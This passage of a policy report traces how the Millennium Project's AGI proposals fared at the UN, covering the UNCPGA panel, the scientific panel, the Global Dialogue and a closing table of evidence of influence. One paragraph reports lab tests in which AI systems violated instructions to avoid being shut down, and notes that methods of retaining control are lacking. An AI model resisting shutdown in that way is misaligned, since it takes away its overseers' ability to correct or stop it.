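AGI doesn't seem to have been a priority in the decision. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press summary of the meeting, doesn't mention AGI. Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, wanted AI governance to support development and keep the gap between rich and poor countries from widening. The EU's speaker emphasised the scientific panel's independence. Glenn and the other signatories of the Club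 of Rome's letter complained that the panel's terms of reference "do not reflect the urgency of addressing AGI".

The Assembly also scheduled a launch event for the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, a first meeting in Geneva in 2026, and another in New York in 2027, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In a press release of 1 July 2026, the United Nations said the Geneva meeting would take place on 6–7 July and that it expected more than 30 members of the scientific panel to attend.

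The panel published its first findings just before that meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) traces the panel's work to *Governing AI for Humanity* and the Compact. AGI appears only once in the executive summary and first two chapters, in a list of what people have meant by AI.

But the experts do write about some of the same dangers as the UNCPGA panel. They warn that in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". Two months earlier, Bengio had expected the loss of human control to be left out. He co-chairs the scientific panel and is the only person on both panels, so he may have helped to get it included.

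That would still be weak evidence that the UNCPGA report influenced the scientific panel. Bengio already knew the research and had warned about loss of control in other work. New evidence, including the laboratory tests, could also have persuaded members who had considered the risk too hypothetical.

The working group on AGI that Glenn still wanted would also have limited power, because the scientific panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The group could tell governments how close self-improving AI seemed to be, or how well safeguards worked, but it couldn't require licences or set up an agency. It might give the Millennium Project's proposals more support only if its findings persuaded governments to act.

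### Glenn's account and the outside evidence

Glenn's May 2026 slides list what he thought should happen next, which shows how far the proposals had got. Member states still had to request a special session. Villalobos was leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute. A draft UN resolution would create a "Committee of the Willing" to study whether an AI or AGI agency was feasible.

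The Millennium Project asked for a group of willing countries in June 2024 and again that September. A year later, it reported that meetings in New York were "paving the way" for an informal group. In May 2026, Glenn was still looking for a resolution to create one, although the group's proposed task had changed from drafting a convention to studying an agency.

He sounded more hopeful about international agreements in July, but the talks he described had no published text or named negotiator. In October, Zugasti was still urging policymakers to consider a convention, certification and an agency, which suggests none of them existed yet.

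As of December 2026, sources outside the Millennium Project confirm the main facts about the UNCPGA. The UN document shows that Han appointed the panel and that the former presidents welcomed its interim report. *Council of Presidents of UN General Assembly Adopts Bratislava Declaration* (2025), from Slovakia's news agency TASR, confirms the meeting and the declaration. The Millennium Project is the main source for the claim that the final report reached the Assembly's President and for what Glenn and Baerbock discussed.

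The scientific panel's report also suggests that the UN had adopted neither a separate AGI Observatory nor an international certification system for AGI by July 2026. The experts describe their panel as the UN's only standing mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI, so no separate observatory was doing that job. They found no common evaluation standards across countries and called the institutions for independent risk assessment "embryonic". An international certification system would have needed both common standards and working institutions.

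The strongest evidence that the Millennium Project changed a policy decision therefore comes from the UNCPGA. Without Glenn, the former presidents might still have discussed AI, but they would probably not have set up a panel specifically on AGI or used the Millennium Project's definition in the panel's instructions. But his advice and contacts explain the decision better than the Delphi ratings do.

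| Body and work | Received | Commissioned or cited | Adopted | Decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National governments, *Work/Technology 2050* | Plausible, but the figure of over 50 countries is unconfirmed | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| European Commission, Glenn's 2023 paper | Yes | Commissioned, according to the Millennium Project | Not established for the 2025–27 plan | Not established |
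| Global Digital Compact, the same paper | Yes | Not in its commitment to a panel and Dialogue | That commitment came from the UN advisory body | No evidence |
| US government, June 2024 briefing sheet | Not established | Not established | Apparently not | No evidence |
| UNCPGA, AGI study and Glenn's advice | Yes | Commissioned a panel report under Glenn | Used the definition of AGI, but did not endorse each recommendation | Probably, because of Glenn |
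| General Assembly, UNCPGA report | Its President did, according to the Millennium Project | Not established | The special session was still only a request in May 2026 | No, for the scientific panel and Dialogue |
| UN scientific panel, UNCPGA report | Known at least to Bengio | Not established | No working group on AGI as of May 2026 | No evidence |
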